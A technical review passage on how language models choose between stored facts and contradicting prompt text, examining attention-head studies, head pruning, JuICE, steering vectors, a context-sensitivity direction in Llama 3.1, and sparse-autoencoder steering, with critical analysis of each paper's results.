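At the end of the prompt, the logits of "Google" and "Apple" did not rise noticeably over roughly the first 15 layers. Both then rose slowly until layer 20, after which the pattern resembled Pythia's. The margins of the attention and MLP blocks stayed close to zero until about layer 23. The last layer supplied about half of each word's final logit, a jump that Dotsinski and colleagues could not explain. The jump may matter little to the competition, since adding the same amount to both logits leaves the gap unchanged.

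The copying head is L27H20. Several heads supported the fact by small margins, with L28H15 and L31H14 having the largest. Switching off L27H20 and boosting the other two at α = 5 each had only a mild effect, with factual answers rising from 15% to 22%. In Pythia-6.9B, boosting three heads had raised factual answers from 30% to about 50%.

Dotsinski and colleagues offer two explanations. Llama may spread the computation across many heads, including early ones, or the logit lens may miss the heads that matter. The lack of a signal in the early layers is weak evidence for either explanation, because the lens is unreliable there, more so in some models than in others.

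That weakness doesn't explain why the *late* heads had small margins, since a late head that strongly lowered "Google" should have shown up. If the readout is the problem, it is probably missing heads that work indirectly. Finding them requires changing each head and checking how the model's output changes.

### Pruning heads found by path patching

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, chose heads by intervention in eight models of up to 13 billion parameters: GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, and two sizes each of OPT, Pythia and Llama 2. Their main prompts are like those of Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, with a false statement about a capital followed by a question. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the false statement.

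They used path patching to score how much each head supports copying. They ran the model on the original prompt but replaced the tested head's output with its output from a second prompt, which has a placeholder for an unknown word instead of "London". Every other head kept its original output.

The score is the amount by which this substitution reduces London's lead:

S = [P(London) − P(Warsaw)]original − [P(London) − P(Warsaw)]patched

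If London leads by 0.5 in the original run and by 0.3 in the patched one, the head scores 0.2, meaning it increased London's lead. A negative score means the head reduced that lead. For recall, Jin and colleagues replace both mentions of "Poland" with the placeholder and measure Warsaw's lead instead. They had first estimated each head's importance from gradients, which indicate how sensitive the prediction is to that head, but gradients also include the influence of other heads.

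They then prune the heads with the most negative scores by setting their outputs to zero. Pruning the heads that most suppress the answer Warsaw increases recall, and pruning those that most suppress London increases copying. Averaged over the eight models, this method, called PH3, raised the share of memorised capitals from 49.7% to 93.7% when used to increase recall. When used to increase copying, it raised copying from 50.3% to 88.8%, although GPT-2 XL reached only 68.9%.

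Jin and colleagues had to prune more than two or three heads to get these results. They tried pruning between 1% and 15% of a model's heads, using 200 prompts to tune the percentage, and 5% usually worked well. That is 60 heads in GPT-2 XL and about 51 in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. They acknowledge that the pruned heads may have other functions and that they did not test how pruning affects the models' general abilities.

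Asking a model for recall could make it recall less often. When the prompt included a sentence telling the model to answer from its internal memory and ignore the context, memorised answers fell from 59.2% to 12.5% in GPT-2 XL and from 60.6% to 0.4% in the larger Llama 2. These models had no training as assistants, so they were unlikely to treat the sentence as an instruction.

Jin and colleagues also tested the heads they found on capitals on three other relations: the official language of a place, the country of a city and the continent of a country. They conclude from the improvements that the method finds "universal" memory and context heads. But all four relations are geographical, so a group of heads that handles places would explain the results equally well. The improvements also varied between relations. In the larger Llama 2, pruning for recall raised the share of memorised answers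 from 1.6% to 71.2% for official languages, but only from 5.6% to 11.9% for continents, where more than 40% of the answers matched neither candidate.

Pruning for copying also helped three models answer questions from retrieved passages. The paper's average gain of 6.2 percentage points came from pruning combined with an added instruction to use the passages, while pruning alone gave 4.8.

Another experiment suggests why a head's role might depend on the prompt. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL a true statement and a false one about the same capital, and it chose the true answer 97.6% of the time. When the prompt contained only a false statement, blocking attention to the country's name in that statement had made the memorised answer less likely. With both statements present, the model instead copied the answer from where the prompt stated it. The model can therefore produce "Warsaw" by recall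 on one prompt and by copying on another, and a head that supports the answer on the first may not support it on the second.

### From one false sentence to a persuasive passage

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested whether heads keep their roles when the prompt includes support for the false claim. They built six sets of about 200 to 500 facts each, which Fouilhé and colleagues later used under the name ParaConflict.

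Each fact appears in three kinds of prompt. The first is an unfinished true sentence with no conflict, such as "Lebron James plays the sport of". The second puts one false sentence before it, saying that he plays tennis. The third is a passage, written from a GPT-4o template, that praises his achievements in tennis and ends with a question and the start of the answer.

Most of the analysis uses facts about capital cities and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google. Li and colleagues removed one head at a time and recorded how the probabilities of the stored answer and the answer stated in the prompt changed. The table lists the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the stated answer when the prompt contained a single false sentence.

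| Head removed | Stated answer, one sentence | Recalled answer, one sentence | Stated answer, passage | Recalled answer, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

With one false sentence in the prompt, removing any of the four heads makes the model favour the stated answer more, so all four suppress copying. With the passage, removing L9H3 or L13H5 makes the model favour the stated answer less, so these two now support copying. Li and colleagues call all four "context heads" and describe L9H3 and L13H5 as turning into "memory heads". By the usual definition, the labels should be swapped, because a head that suppresses the stated answer favours memory.

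They conclude that influential heads contribute to both recall and copying, and that a head's input from earlier layers determines which one it supports. They call this a superposition of contextual information and parametric memory.

General damage to the model could produce some of the same results. On passage prompts, Gemma gave the recalled answer an average probability of about 0.03, so it could hardly fall. Removing nearly any whole attention or MLP block raised that probability. On prompts without a conflict, where Gemma was usually right, removing nearly any block lowered the probability of the same answer. Heimersheim and Nanda had warned about this kind of false improvement.

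Damage can't explain every result in the table, because removing L8H0 or L15H6 made the recalled answer slightly less likely even with the passage. But it might explain the results for the two heads that changed sides. Comparing each head's direct contribution to the two logits on both kinds of prompt would show whether its own output had changed.

It is also unclear which difference between the prompts causes the switch. Fouilhé and colleagues describe Li's result as heads switching roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. But the passage is a much larger change, since it names the false answer several times, adds about a hundred tokens and includes a question. In Pythia, stating the false capital twice was enough to make the model copy it in nearly every answer.

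### Why removing more heads can help less

If each head had a fixed role, removing several heads that work against recall should help recall at least as much as removing one. Li and colleagues ranked Gemma's heads on a small sample of passage prompts by how much removing each one raised the recalled answer. They then removed the top-ranked heads together on the remaining prompts.

| Heads removed | Probability of the recalled answer |
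|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Top 1 | 0.12 |
| Top 3 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.14 |

Effects on probabilities don't add even when effects on logits do, so we can't infer much about interaction from the step from 0.12 to 0.24. The fall to 0.14 is more informative. If each removal lowered London relative to every other word and the effects added, removing more heads could not make London more likely. Some of the heads ranked fourth to tenth may have looked useful only by chance in the small sample, or removing the earlier heads may have changed what the later ones did.

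Li and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified transformer with two layers and one head in each. The two heads can copy by induction, with the first enabling the second to find the word to copy. The second head's weights also let it attend to a subject, such as "Poland", and write the stored answer. With both words in the prompt, the model recalls the fact if

exp(C₂) · C₄ > exp(C₁) · C₃

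and copies if the inequality points the other way. C₁ and C₂ are the second head's attention scores for the word to copy and for the subject. C₃ and C₄ are the strengths with which it writes the copied word and the stored answer. The attention scores appear as exponentials because of the softmax, so a small advantage in attention can outweigh a large one in writing strength.

Suppose C₁ is 3, C₂ is 2, and the writing strengths are both 1. The two sides are about 7 and 20, and the model copies. Removing either head stops the copying, so a test of one head at a time labels both as context heads. But without the first head, the second can no longer locate the word to copy, so it attends mainly to the subject and recalls the fact. Removing both heads therefore stops the recall as well.

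The proof shows that one head can do both jobs and that, in an even simpler setting, ordinary training can produce such a head. It doesn't show that L9H3 or L13H5 works this way.

### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues propose a remedy called JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), which has one stage for choosing heads and another for changing them.

To choose heads that increase recall, they test four facts in all three kinds of prompt. They scale each head's output up and down by several factors and record the change in the probability of the true answer. They discard any head whose total effect is negative on any kind of prompt. They then keep the remaining heads with the largest combined effect, one set for scaling up and one for scaling down. Each set has five heads in the smaller models and ten in the larger ones.

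The model runs twice on each prompt. During the first run, which is normal, the program saves the outputs of the chosen heads. During the second, it adds a multiple of each saved output to that head's new output. The multiple is positive for one set of heads and negative for the other, and the researchers tune both multiples on validation data.

In an invented example, a late head adds 4 to the logit of "London" in the normal run. After the program changes an earlier head, the late head adds 3 to the logit of "Warsaw" instead. Setting the late head's output to zero would remove that 3. Subtracting the output saved from the normal run keeps it, and lowers the logit of "London" by 4.

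The next table gives the share of correct answers on passage prompts, averaged over the six relations. Every intervention used heads chosen on capitals alone. The one-pass version chooses heads as JuICE does but scales their current outputs in a single run. PH3 used 200 examples to choose its heads, while the other two used four.

| Model | Unchanged | PH3 | One pass | JuICE | Unchanged, no conflict |
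|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.2% | 42.4% | 52.7% | 73.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2% | 54.5% | 71.1% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.4% | 39.2% | 73.7% | 84.7% | 78.7% |
| OLMo 7B | 1.8% | 62.3% | 63.4% | 66.5% | 77.0% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 50.2% | 62.4% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 0.0% | 43.2% | 51.6% | 63.5% | 59.8% |

In several models, JuICE brought accuracy back to about what it was with no false statement in the prompt. The stored facts were therefore still accessible despite the persuasive passage, even though the unchanged models almost never gave them. The second run raised accuracy in all six models, by 3 points in OLMo and 21 in Gemma.

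Some of the gain from JuICE is unrelated to conflict. When the prompt contained no false statement, StableLM completed only 6.3% of the sentences about books with the right author, and JuICE raised this to 56.2%. The chosen heads may affect whether the model continues with a name, as well as which name it produces.

PH3 was more competitive when the prompt contained a single false sentence. In Llama 2 it reached 82.0%, compared with 82.5% for JuICE, and in OLMo it did slightly better than JuICE. Li and colleagues say that PH3's heads transfer from capitals to official languages but not to company headquarters. Their results support this for Gemma, where PH3 reached only 22.4% on headquarters. In Llama 2, however, it reached 74.0% on headquarters, practically the same as JuICE, and dropped to 12.1% when the passage replaced the sentence. Changing the form of the conflict therefore affected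 PH3 more in that model than changing the subject did.

JuICE can also increase copying, using heads chosen for that purpose. In one of the five tests, the prompt contains an instruction to write a quote ending in "early", followed by the opening "Better late than", so the proverb's usual ending, "never", competes with the instruction. Average accuracy across the five tests rose from 43.4% to 66.8% in Llama 3, but only from 48.3% to 52.2% in Phi-2.

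JuICE, like boosting L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2, requires someone to decide in advance whether to trust the stored fact or the prompt. It is more practical because it doesn't need the position of the false word, but it roughly doubles the computation needed to process the prompt.

### What this means for Llama 3.1

Dotsinski and colleagues gained only 7 points in Llama 3.1. When the prompt contained a single false sentence, JuICE raised correct answers in the model's immediate predecessor, Llama 3 8B, from 11.0% to 84.2% by changing at most 20 of its 1,024 heads. This makes it less likely that recall and copying in Llama 3.1 are spread across too many heads for a small group to change the outcome. Dotsinski and colleagues may instead have chosen the wrong heads by relying on the margins.

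The two experiments differ in more than the choice of heads, though. Li and colleagues changed more heads, and scaled each head's whole output instead of its attention to one word. Their prompts cover different facts and don't begin with "Redefine". A plain instruction to ignore the preceding statement alone raised Llama 3's accuracy on these prompts to 70.1%, so their conflicts may be easier to overturn. Running JuICE on the "Redefine" prompts in Llama 3.1 would be a direct test.

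JuICE also doesn't show that the chosen heads determine the answer when nobody intervenes. It can multiply a head's output by as much as −3, which reverses and enlarges it, a stronger change than the α of −0.7 for L15H7. In the newer models, changing a small number of heads is enough to control the answer, but how much those heads ordinarily contribute is still unknown.

### Late copying and the words around the name

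Several studies find the most influential heads mostly in the final layers. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) finds this for conflicts between inconsistent facts in a model's own weights. It also finds influential heads in layer 0 of Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-2.7B, but treats these with caution because the logit lens is less reliable there. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) studies LLaVA-NeXT, a model that reads images as well as text, when a picture contradicts what the model has learned. The 20 heads that most favour stored knowledge and the 20 that most favour the picture are concentrated in the final layers.

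This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods tend to pick out late heads even if earlier ones are necessary. The logit lens measures what a head adds directly to the output, and Jin's path patching measures the same thing plus effects that pass through MLP blocks.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* by controlling which layers can read a word. They study copying without any conflict in one 36-layer model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They put one of 100 famous names into one of five templates, such as a statement that a visitor signed the register with the name "Einstein", and then ask for the name.

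One of their interventions, "attention lobotomy", sets chosen attention weights to zero after the softmax, which is attention modification with α = 0. The other, "genie-in-a-bottle", lets only a window of consecutive layers read the name, and takes three runs. The first run processes the prompt up to the start of the window and saves the vector at the name. The second inserts that vector at the start of the window and saves the last position's vector at the end of the window. The third inserts this last-position vector into a prompt with an unrelated word in place of the name, and lets the model finish.

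Windows of layers in the first half of the network never recovered the name, while a window of twelve layers in the second half could recover it almost every time. Two groups of layers contributed most to the recovery, one around layer 20 and one near the end. Layers around 24 contributed little. Blocking attention to the name in eight layers at a time did the most harm in the same two groups.

However, late layers aren't sufficient on every prompt. Before this test, He and colleagues excluded examples where the model went wrong when the words around the name could no longer attend to it. In those examples, copying depends on more than the last position reading the name.

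To examine this dependence separately, they stopped the surrounding words from attending to the name but let the last position attend to everything. Almost half the time, the model then gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the templates it often failed altogether, for example answering "Mouse" when asked to pick out the person from a list that contained "Nobel" and "mouse".

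The surrounding words could be storing copies of the name that the last position then reads. To test this, He and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the name, leaving only the surrounding words. Almost every answer was wrong, so those words generally don't contain the name. The exception was a short description that was both true of the person and closely associated with them. Adding "a physicist" after "Einstein" sometimes let the model recover the name, while "a human" or a wrong profession hardly helped.

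The surrounding words seem to help the last position attend to the name. In the two templates that failed most, the last position's attention to the name dropped sharply in the late layers once the other words could no longer attend to it. Restoring that attention to its previous values corrected almost all the answers, counting another name for the right person as correct. In these two templates, letting the surrounding words attend to the name in only layers 5 and 6 substantially improved exact copying.

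The head margins that Dotsinski and colleagues computed for Llama would not show an effect that starts in layer 5 at a position other than the last. The early layers, which show little effect in those margins, could therefore be preparing the copy. This inference comes from one Qwen model on prompts without false facts, but it is a specific reason to distrust the margins.

It also suggests how a head could change sides while its weights stay the same. If the words around an answer influence where later heads attend, a head that attends to "Poland" after one false sentence might attend to "London" after a passage full of claims about London. Nobody has checked this for L9H3 or L13H5.

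### Whether "memory head" names a property of the head

A head's weights determine what it writes when it attends to a given word, but whether that output favours the recalled answer also depends on which word it attends to and which two answers compete. L10H7 in GPT-2 counts as a memory head on the "Redefine" prompts only because the word it suppresses there is false. Some of Pythia's heads favour the recalled answer for some categories of answer and the prompt's answer for others, and two of the four Gemma heads switched when the false claim was lengthened from a sentence to a passage.

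Some heads are more consistent. JuICE keeps only heads that help on all three kinds of prompt, and such heads exist in all six models. They were chosen using four facts about capitals, but they also worked for athletes, authors and companies. They deserve a general label more than the heads Jin and colleagues call universal, which only had to work on places. But the selection shows only that *scaling* these heads has a consistent effect, and scaling can change a head's output far beyond its normal range.

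"Memory head" is therefore best understood as describing what a head does on a particular set of prompts, which may be narrow or broad. To make it a property of the head, researchers would need a rule that predicts whether the head will promote the stored fact or the contradicting statement on a new prompt. McDougall and colleagues partly derived such a rule for L10H7 from its weights. For Gemma's L9H3, a first step would be to turn the single false sentence into the passage one change at a time, adding a repetition, then the question, then the supporting claims, and to record where the head's contribution changes sign.

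## Steering the choice with a direction in the model's activations

Attention heads are hard to use for controlling the choice, because a head that supports recall on a short prompt can support copying on a longer one. Several groups have instead looked for a direction in the residual stream, which is a vector of the same length as the stream. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this vector to change the model's behavior is called steering. If the stream differs consistently between prompts that lead to copying and prompts that lead to recall, the vector can be computed by subtracting the recall activations from the copying activations. Adding it should then push the model toward copying, and subtracting it should push the model toward recall, whether the answer is a company, a capital or a language.

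### A vector built from relevant and irrelevant sentences

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, built such a vector from 7,642 items covering 27 of ParaRel's relations. They paired each subject with a false answer and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini write one relevant and one irrelevant sentence containing that answer, each 12 to 16 words long. In one item, the question is which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on, the true answer is Antarctica, and the false answer is the Americas. The relevant sentence states that the ridge is in the Americas, while the irrelevant one states that the Americas have become a popular source of heirloom seeds.

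A model should tend to copy after the relevant sentence and recall after the irrelevant one. Farahani and colleagues saved the residual stream in both cases, averaged it over all the items and subtracted one average from the other:

v = μ(irrelevant) − μ(relevant)

On a new prompt they add a multiple of this vector while the model runs:

h ← h + α·v

A positive α should favour recall, and a negative α should favour copying. A separate v was computed for every layer and for three positions: the subject, the false answer (called the object in the paper) and the last token.

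The experiments used Gemma2-2B, T5Gemma-2B and the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2. T5Gemma has a separate encoder that reads the whole prompt before a decoder writes the answer, while the other two are decoder-only models. The context came before the question in some prompts and after it in others.

The test questions come from PopQA and EntityQuestions, two collections of short questions about people, places and works. Farahani and colleagues kept questions for which the model could produce the true answer without a context and the false answer when a context asserted it. When steering toward recall, they used contexts that state the false answer outright, such as a sentence giving the wrong birthplace "according to records". When steering toward copying, they used vague sentences that only mention the false answer, such as "Official logs include the Dublin entry."

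### Results in both directions

The table gives the share of answers that exactly match the target, at whichever layer worked best. The target is the true answer for recall (α = 30) and the false one for copying (α = −3).

| Test | Gemma2-2B | T5Gemma-2B | OLMo-2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, PopQA, main result | 66% | 74% | – |
| Recall, PopQA, context first | 54% | 70% | 52% |
| Recall, EntityQuestions, context first | 43% | 68% | 54% |
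| Copying, PopQA, main result | 34% | 46% | – |
| Copying, PopQA, context first | 3% | 21% | 8% |
| Copying, EntityQuestions, context first | 3% | 31% | 10% |

The main results probably come from prompts with the question first, since they differ from the context-first results for the same models and questions. If so, the order matters a lot for copying, which fell in Gemma from 34% with the question first to 3% with the context first. The paper's text says the results on EntityQuestions are similar to the main ones, but the context-first copying rates of 3%, 31% and 10% don't fit that description. An earlier version gave 38% for Gemma and 39% for T5Gemma.

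Before steering, the models almost never gave the true answer when the context stated a falsehood, so the recovery to 66% and 74% is large. These peaks may be somewhat inflated, because they come from the best of many layers and possibly from few questions. The paper gives 50 questions per benchmark in one passage, 300 in another, and describes averages over 1,000 pairs in a third.

Farahani and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less probable under a language model, to check whether steering damages the output. At α = ±100, perplexity rose enormously and the output collapsed, even though scores for overlap with the target were often high. At ±1, the steering was too weak to change the answers. They describe +30 and −3 as the stable range, but also list sharp rises in perplexity as a drawback of restoring recall at +30. The paper shows perplexity only as curves,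 so the size of these rises is hard to judge.

### Testing the claim that copying is easier to induce

Farahani and colleagues found that copying is easier to induce than recall. Steering with α = −3 was enough to induce copying at the subject, the false answer or the last token, and it raised perplexity only slightly. Inducing recall took α = +30 and worked only at the false answer. Steering at the other two positions made copying less frequent but didn't restore recall of the stored fact.

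They attribute this to a change in attention. When they add the vector at the false answer, later layers attend less to that word and more to the subject, and the true answer becomes more likely than the false one. They argue that the model is already relying on the context by the last token. Several captions state that recall, like copying, can be restored from every position, which contradicts the main text. The captions for copying use the same wording, so it was probably carried over by mistake.

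Steering restored recall more often than it induced copying in every comparison in the table. For Gemma with the context first, the success rates were 54% for recall and 3% for copying. Inducing copying is therefore "easier" only in that it needs a smaller factor, works at more positions and reduces fluency less.

The factors are hard to compare, though, because the best layers differ. Recall returned most often after steering in early layers (around layer 6 in Gemma and layer 3 in T5Gemma), while steering affected copying most around layers 10 to 12. The false answer is the same word in both kinds of sentence, so its two average vectors may still be close together in early layers, making v short. If v had a length of 0.5 at layer 6 and 5 at layer 11, α = 30 at layer 6 and α = −3 at layer 11 would both add a vector of length 15. The tested values also jump from 3 to 30, so the smallest factor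 that restores recall could be anywhere between them.

The prompts also give copying an advantage. The system prompt tells the model to copy the exact answer from the context, and to use its own knowledge only if the answer is absent or unclear there. When the context plainly states a wrong birthplace, steering towards recall has to overcome this instruction. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction may shape the boundary they are studying.

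The contexts make copying harder. "Official logs include the Dublin entry" doesn't answer the question, so a model steered toward copying has to give a word unrelated to the question. This may be why the copying rates are low. Since the contexts, the layers and the fit with the instruction all change together, the experiment can't isolate an asymmetry between copying and recall. Isolating one would require steering the same prompts toward copying and toward recall at the same layer, and comparing the lengths of the vectors added.

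Steering at the last token may also fail for a reason specific to this vector. Two other studies restored recall by changing the residual stream only at the last position, in the middle layers of larger models, so intervening there isn't always too late.

### What the vector represents

The vector v may not be the fundamental control signal that Farahani and colleagues call it. They built it from a difference in relevance, and a model can represent a sentence as relevant without relying on it. All the relevant sentences are also false, so v may combine relevance with any signal that the context contradicts a stored fact. Adding a set of relevant *true* sentences would help separate the two.

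The sentences in the published examples also differ in word order. The irrelevant sentence begins with the false answer, while the relevant one names the subject and relation first. In a decoder model, v at the false answer may therefore partly reflect whether the subject and relation have already appeared. This could help the model find an answer, but it has no bearing on whether the answer is correct.

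If v is a vector for relevance, adding it should make a model ignore accurate contexts too. One could test this by including in the prompt a true answer that the model doesn't know, then adding v with α = 30. If the model stops giving that answer, steering towards "recall" has the same drawback as strengthening L10H7, which also suppressed correct answers.

Steering with α = 1 moves the average relevant case exactly onto the average irrelevant one at the chosen layer and position. If the model's choice depended mainly on that difference, this should often have changed the answer, but it didn't. The model's ordinary choice probably also depends on other positions or layers, or on differences between individual prompts that the averages hide. Steering with α = 30 can make the model recall the fact, but it shifts the activations by thirty times the difference between the two averages.

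### A knob in Llama 3.1

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for how a model represents the choice between its stored knowledge and the prompt. They gave the model a context such as "The capital of France is London", a question about the capital, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. Only the instruction differs between the two versions of a prompt, so the false statement is equally relevant in both. They measured pair accuracy, the share of prompt pairs for which the model answers both versions correctly, in this case "Paris" when told to ignore the context and "London" when told to listen to it.

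Minder and colleagues did most of their work on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they first trained further on this task. They then patched the model by replacing the outputs of attention blocks at the last token with those from the version of the prompt that had the opposite instruction. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. When they switched the model to the context, however, the context's answer remained improbable until after layer 24. They infer that the middle layers record which source to use and that later layers retrieve the answer. The stored answer and the stated one enter at partly different layers, but they could not patch in either one effectively without including layer 24.

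They then looked for a single direction, u, in the stream after layer 16. Keeping the model's weights fixed, they trained u so that exchanging only the component along it between the two versions of a prompt would exchange their answers. Once they had u, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the component by hand:

h ← h − (u·h)u + c·u

Setting c = 6 should make the model follow the context, and c = −6 should make it use its stored knowledge. The intervention changes the residual stream only along u. On questions covering 23 relations, with longer false paragraphs as contexts, steering gave a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when the instruction was present and the stream was unchanged.

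Training selects the direction for its ability to change answers, so some success is likely, and the direction might work through a route that the model doesn't ordinarily use. Tests on models that Minder and colleagues had not used to train the direction provide better evidence. In the original instruct model, without further training or examples, the same direction gave 73%, well above what that model achieved by following the written instruction. In the base model it gave 0% without examples, but with ten examples in the prompt, the base model did better than the steered fine-tuned model. Versions of Llama that separated the two instructions more widely along u were also better at the task (correlation 0.908). Minder and colleagues found comparable directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B.

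Pair accuracy also limits how much the success rates of recall and copying can differ. An item counts only if both settings work, so an accuracy of 83% means that recall and copying each succeeded on at least 83% of the items. The comparison uses the same context, layer and position for both, unlike the experiment with the relevance vector. Minder and colleagues tuned the values of c, so the equal settings don't prove that the two pushes are equally large. But copying doesn't have to be much easier to induce than recall.

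These results also help explain why Dotsinski and colleagues found margins close to zero in Llama 3.1 8B until about layer 23. A signal at layer 16 that only marks which source to use need not raise the logit of "Paris" or "London", so inspecting the logits could miss it. This explanation is tentative because Minder and colleagues traced the layers in a model they had trained to switch sources on command.

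The method works best when the context contains the exact answer. In one arithmetic item, the context redefines 5 as 9 and the model must work out (5 + 1)/2, so the answer based on the context is 5. The models were generally worse at items that require a calculation like this than at items where the context states the answer. The direction may therefore control copying better than it controls reasoning from the context.

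### Editing sparse features

Adding a vector to the stream can change many things at once, because the same numbers take part in representing many different concepts. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, try to make a narrower edit with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary:

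h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + b

Each f is a fixed direction, each z is its strength in the current vector, and b is a constant. Most strengths are zero. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing.

SpARE starts with prompts on which the model has to choose between a passage and its own knowledge. It sorts them by whether the model copied or recalled, then picks the features whose strengths at the last token best predict which it did. To steer towards recall, it removes the features associated with copying and adds the ones associated with recall, up to their usual strength. If a copying feature usually has a strength of 4 but is now at 3, SpARE removes 3. If a recall feature usually has a strength of 5 but is now at 2, SpARE adds 3. It then multiplies the change by a tuned factor before adding it to the residual stream.

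Zhao and colleagues tested SpARE on NQSwap, Longpre and colleagues' question set with substituted answers, and on a second set, Macnoise. Each prompt began with three worked examples whose passages agreed with the original answers, so the examples didn't indicate which source to prefer. The table gives the share of exact matches.

| Model and test set | Recall, unchanged | Recall, SpARE | Copying, unchanged | Copying, SpARE |
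|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, NQSwap | 26.6% | 47.5% | 42.7% | 77.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, NQSwap | 22.2% | 43.8% | 41.7% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, NQSwap | 26.3% | 44.1% | 46.0% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, Macnoise | 19.0% | 30.7% | 69.4% | 92.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, Macnoise | 22.4% | 35.4% | 62.4% | 87.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Macnoise | 17.1% | 35.5% | 59.3% | 88.0% |

Across all six cases, SpARE improved recall by 12 to 22 percentage points and copying by 23 to 35. Zhao and colleagues also looked at just the prompts where steering had to change the answer, and found that every method they tested was worse at switching models from copying to recall than from recall to copying. They attribute this to the models' general tendency to follow the context.

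The difference could be partly because the model may not store some of the original answers. It also depends on the method and the measure. ActAdd, an older method that adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, raised recall more than copying in five of the six cases. In Llama 3 on NQSwap, for example, recall rose by 11 points and copying by 9. The unchanged models copied more often than they recalled, which left more room for recall to improve.

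Interventions on attention heads also give inconsistent results. In Pythia-1.4B, reversing L15H7 induced copying far more effectively than strengthening it restored recall, whereas Jin and colleagues' head pruning worked well in both directions. Copying is therefore often, but not always, easier to induce than recall. This asymmetry may come from how strongly a particular prompt favours the context rather than from a general difference between the two mechanisms.

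SpARE edits few features, less than 0.05% of the autoencoder features in six layers of Gemma 2 9B, but these features seem to do more than choose a source. When Zhao and colleagues removed the features for the unwanted behaviour without adding those for the wanted one, the models gave neither the recalled nor the stated answer. If the features encoded only which source to use, removing those for copying should have left some recall. Adding the features for the wanted behaviour without removing the others gave worse results than no steering.

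The same study found that a simple classifier could detect from the residual stream at the last token whether a passage conflicted with the original answer. The classifier worked best on the middle layers, where SpARE was also most effective in Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Llama and Gemma may therefore represent a conflict before they select an answer. However, the substituted names in NQSwap can make a passage awkward, and the classifier could have learned to detect this awkwardness instead of the conflict.

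### One direction and many heads

One direction could control the choice for all kinds of facts even though Pythia-6.9B has some heads that matter for organisations and others that matter for places, because a change in the residual stream at the last position can redirect many later heads at once. One head might then attend to "Poland" instead of "London", and another to "iPhone" instead of "Google", but each would still write only the kind of word that its weights allow.

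Minder and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 this way, with a general signal in the middle layers and separate retrieval later. They suggest that layer 24 loads either the stored or the stated answer, depending on the signal. This could also explain how a head promotes the stored answer in one prompt and the stated answer in another while its weights stay fixed. However, the heads that specialise by category are in Pythia and the knob is in Llama, and no experiment has yet set the knob in one model and measured how the contributions of that model's specialised heads change.

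The vector of Farahani and colleagues could work on many relations even if they don't share a direction, because it is an average over 27 relations. In the extreme case, each relation would have its own direction at right angles to all the others. The average would then contain one twenty-seventh of each, and multiplying it by 30 would restore each to slightly more than its original strength. That would explain why α = 1 has so little effect and α = 30 so much, although the partial success of α = −3 suggests that the relations have at least something in common.

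Minder and colleagues provide stronger evidence for a shared direction, because their direction also worked on arithmetic and on questions that need an extra step of reasoning, though they used neither to find it. The test templates for the relevance vector include relations outside the original 27, such as authors and spouses. Separate scores for those relations would show how far the vector generalises.
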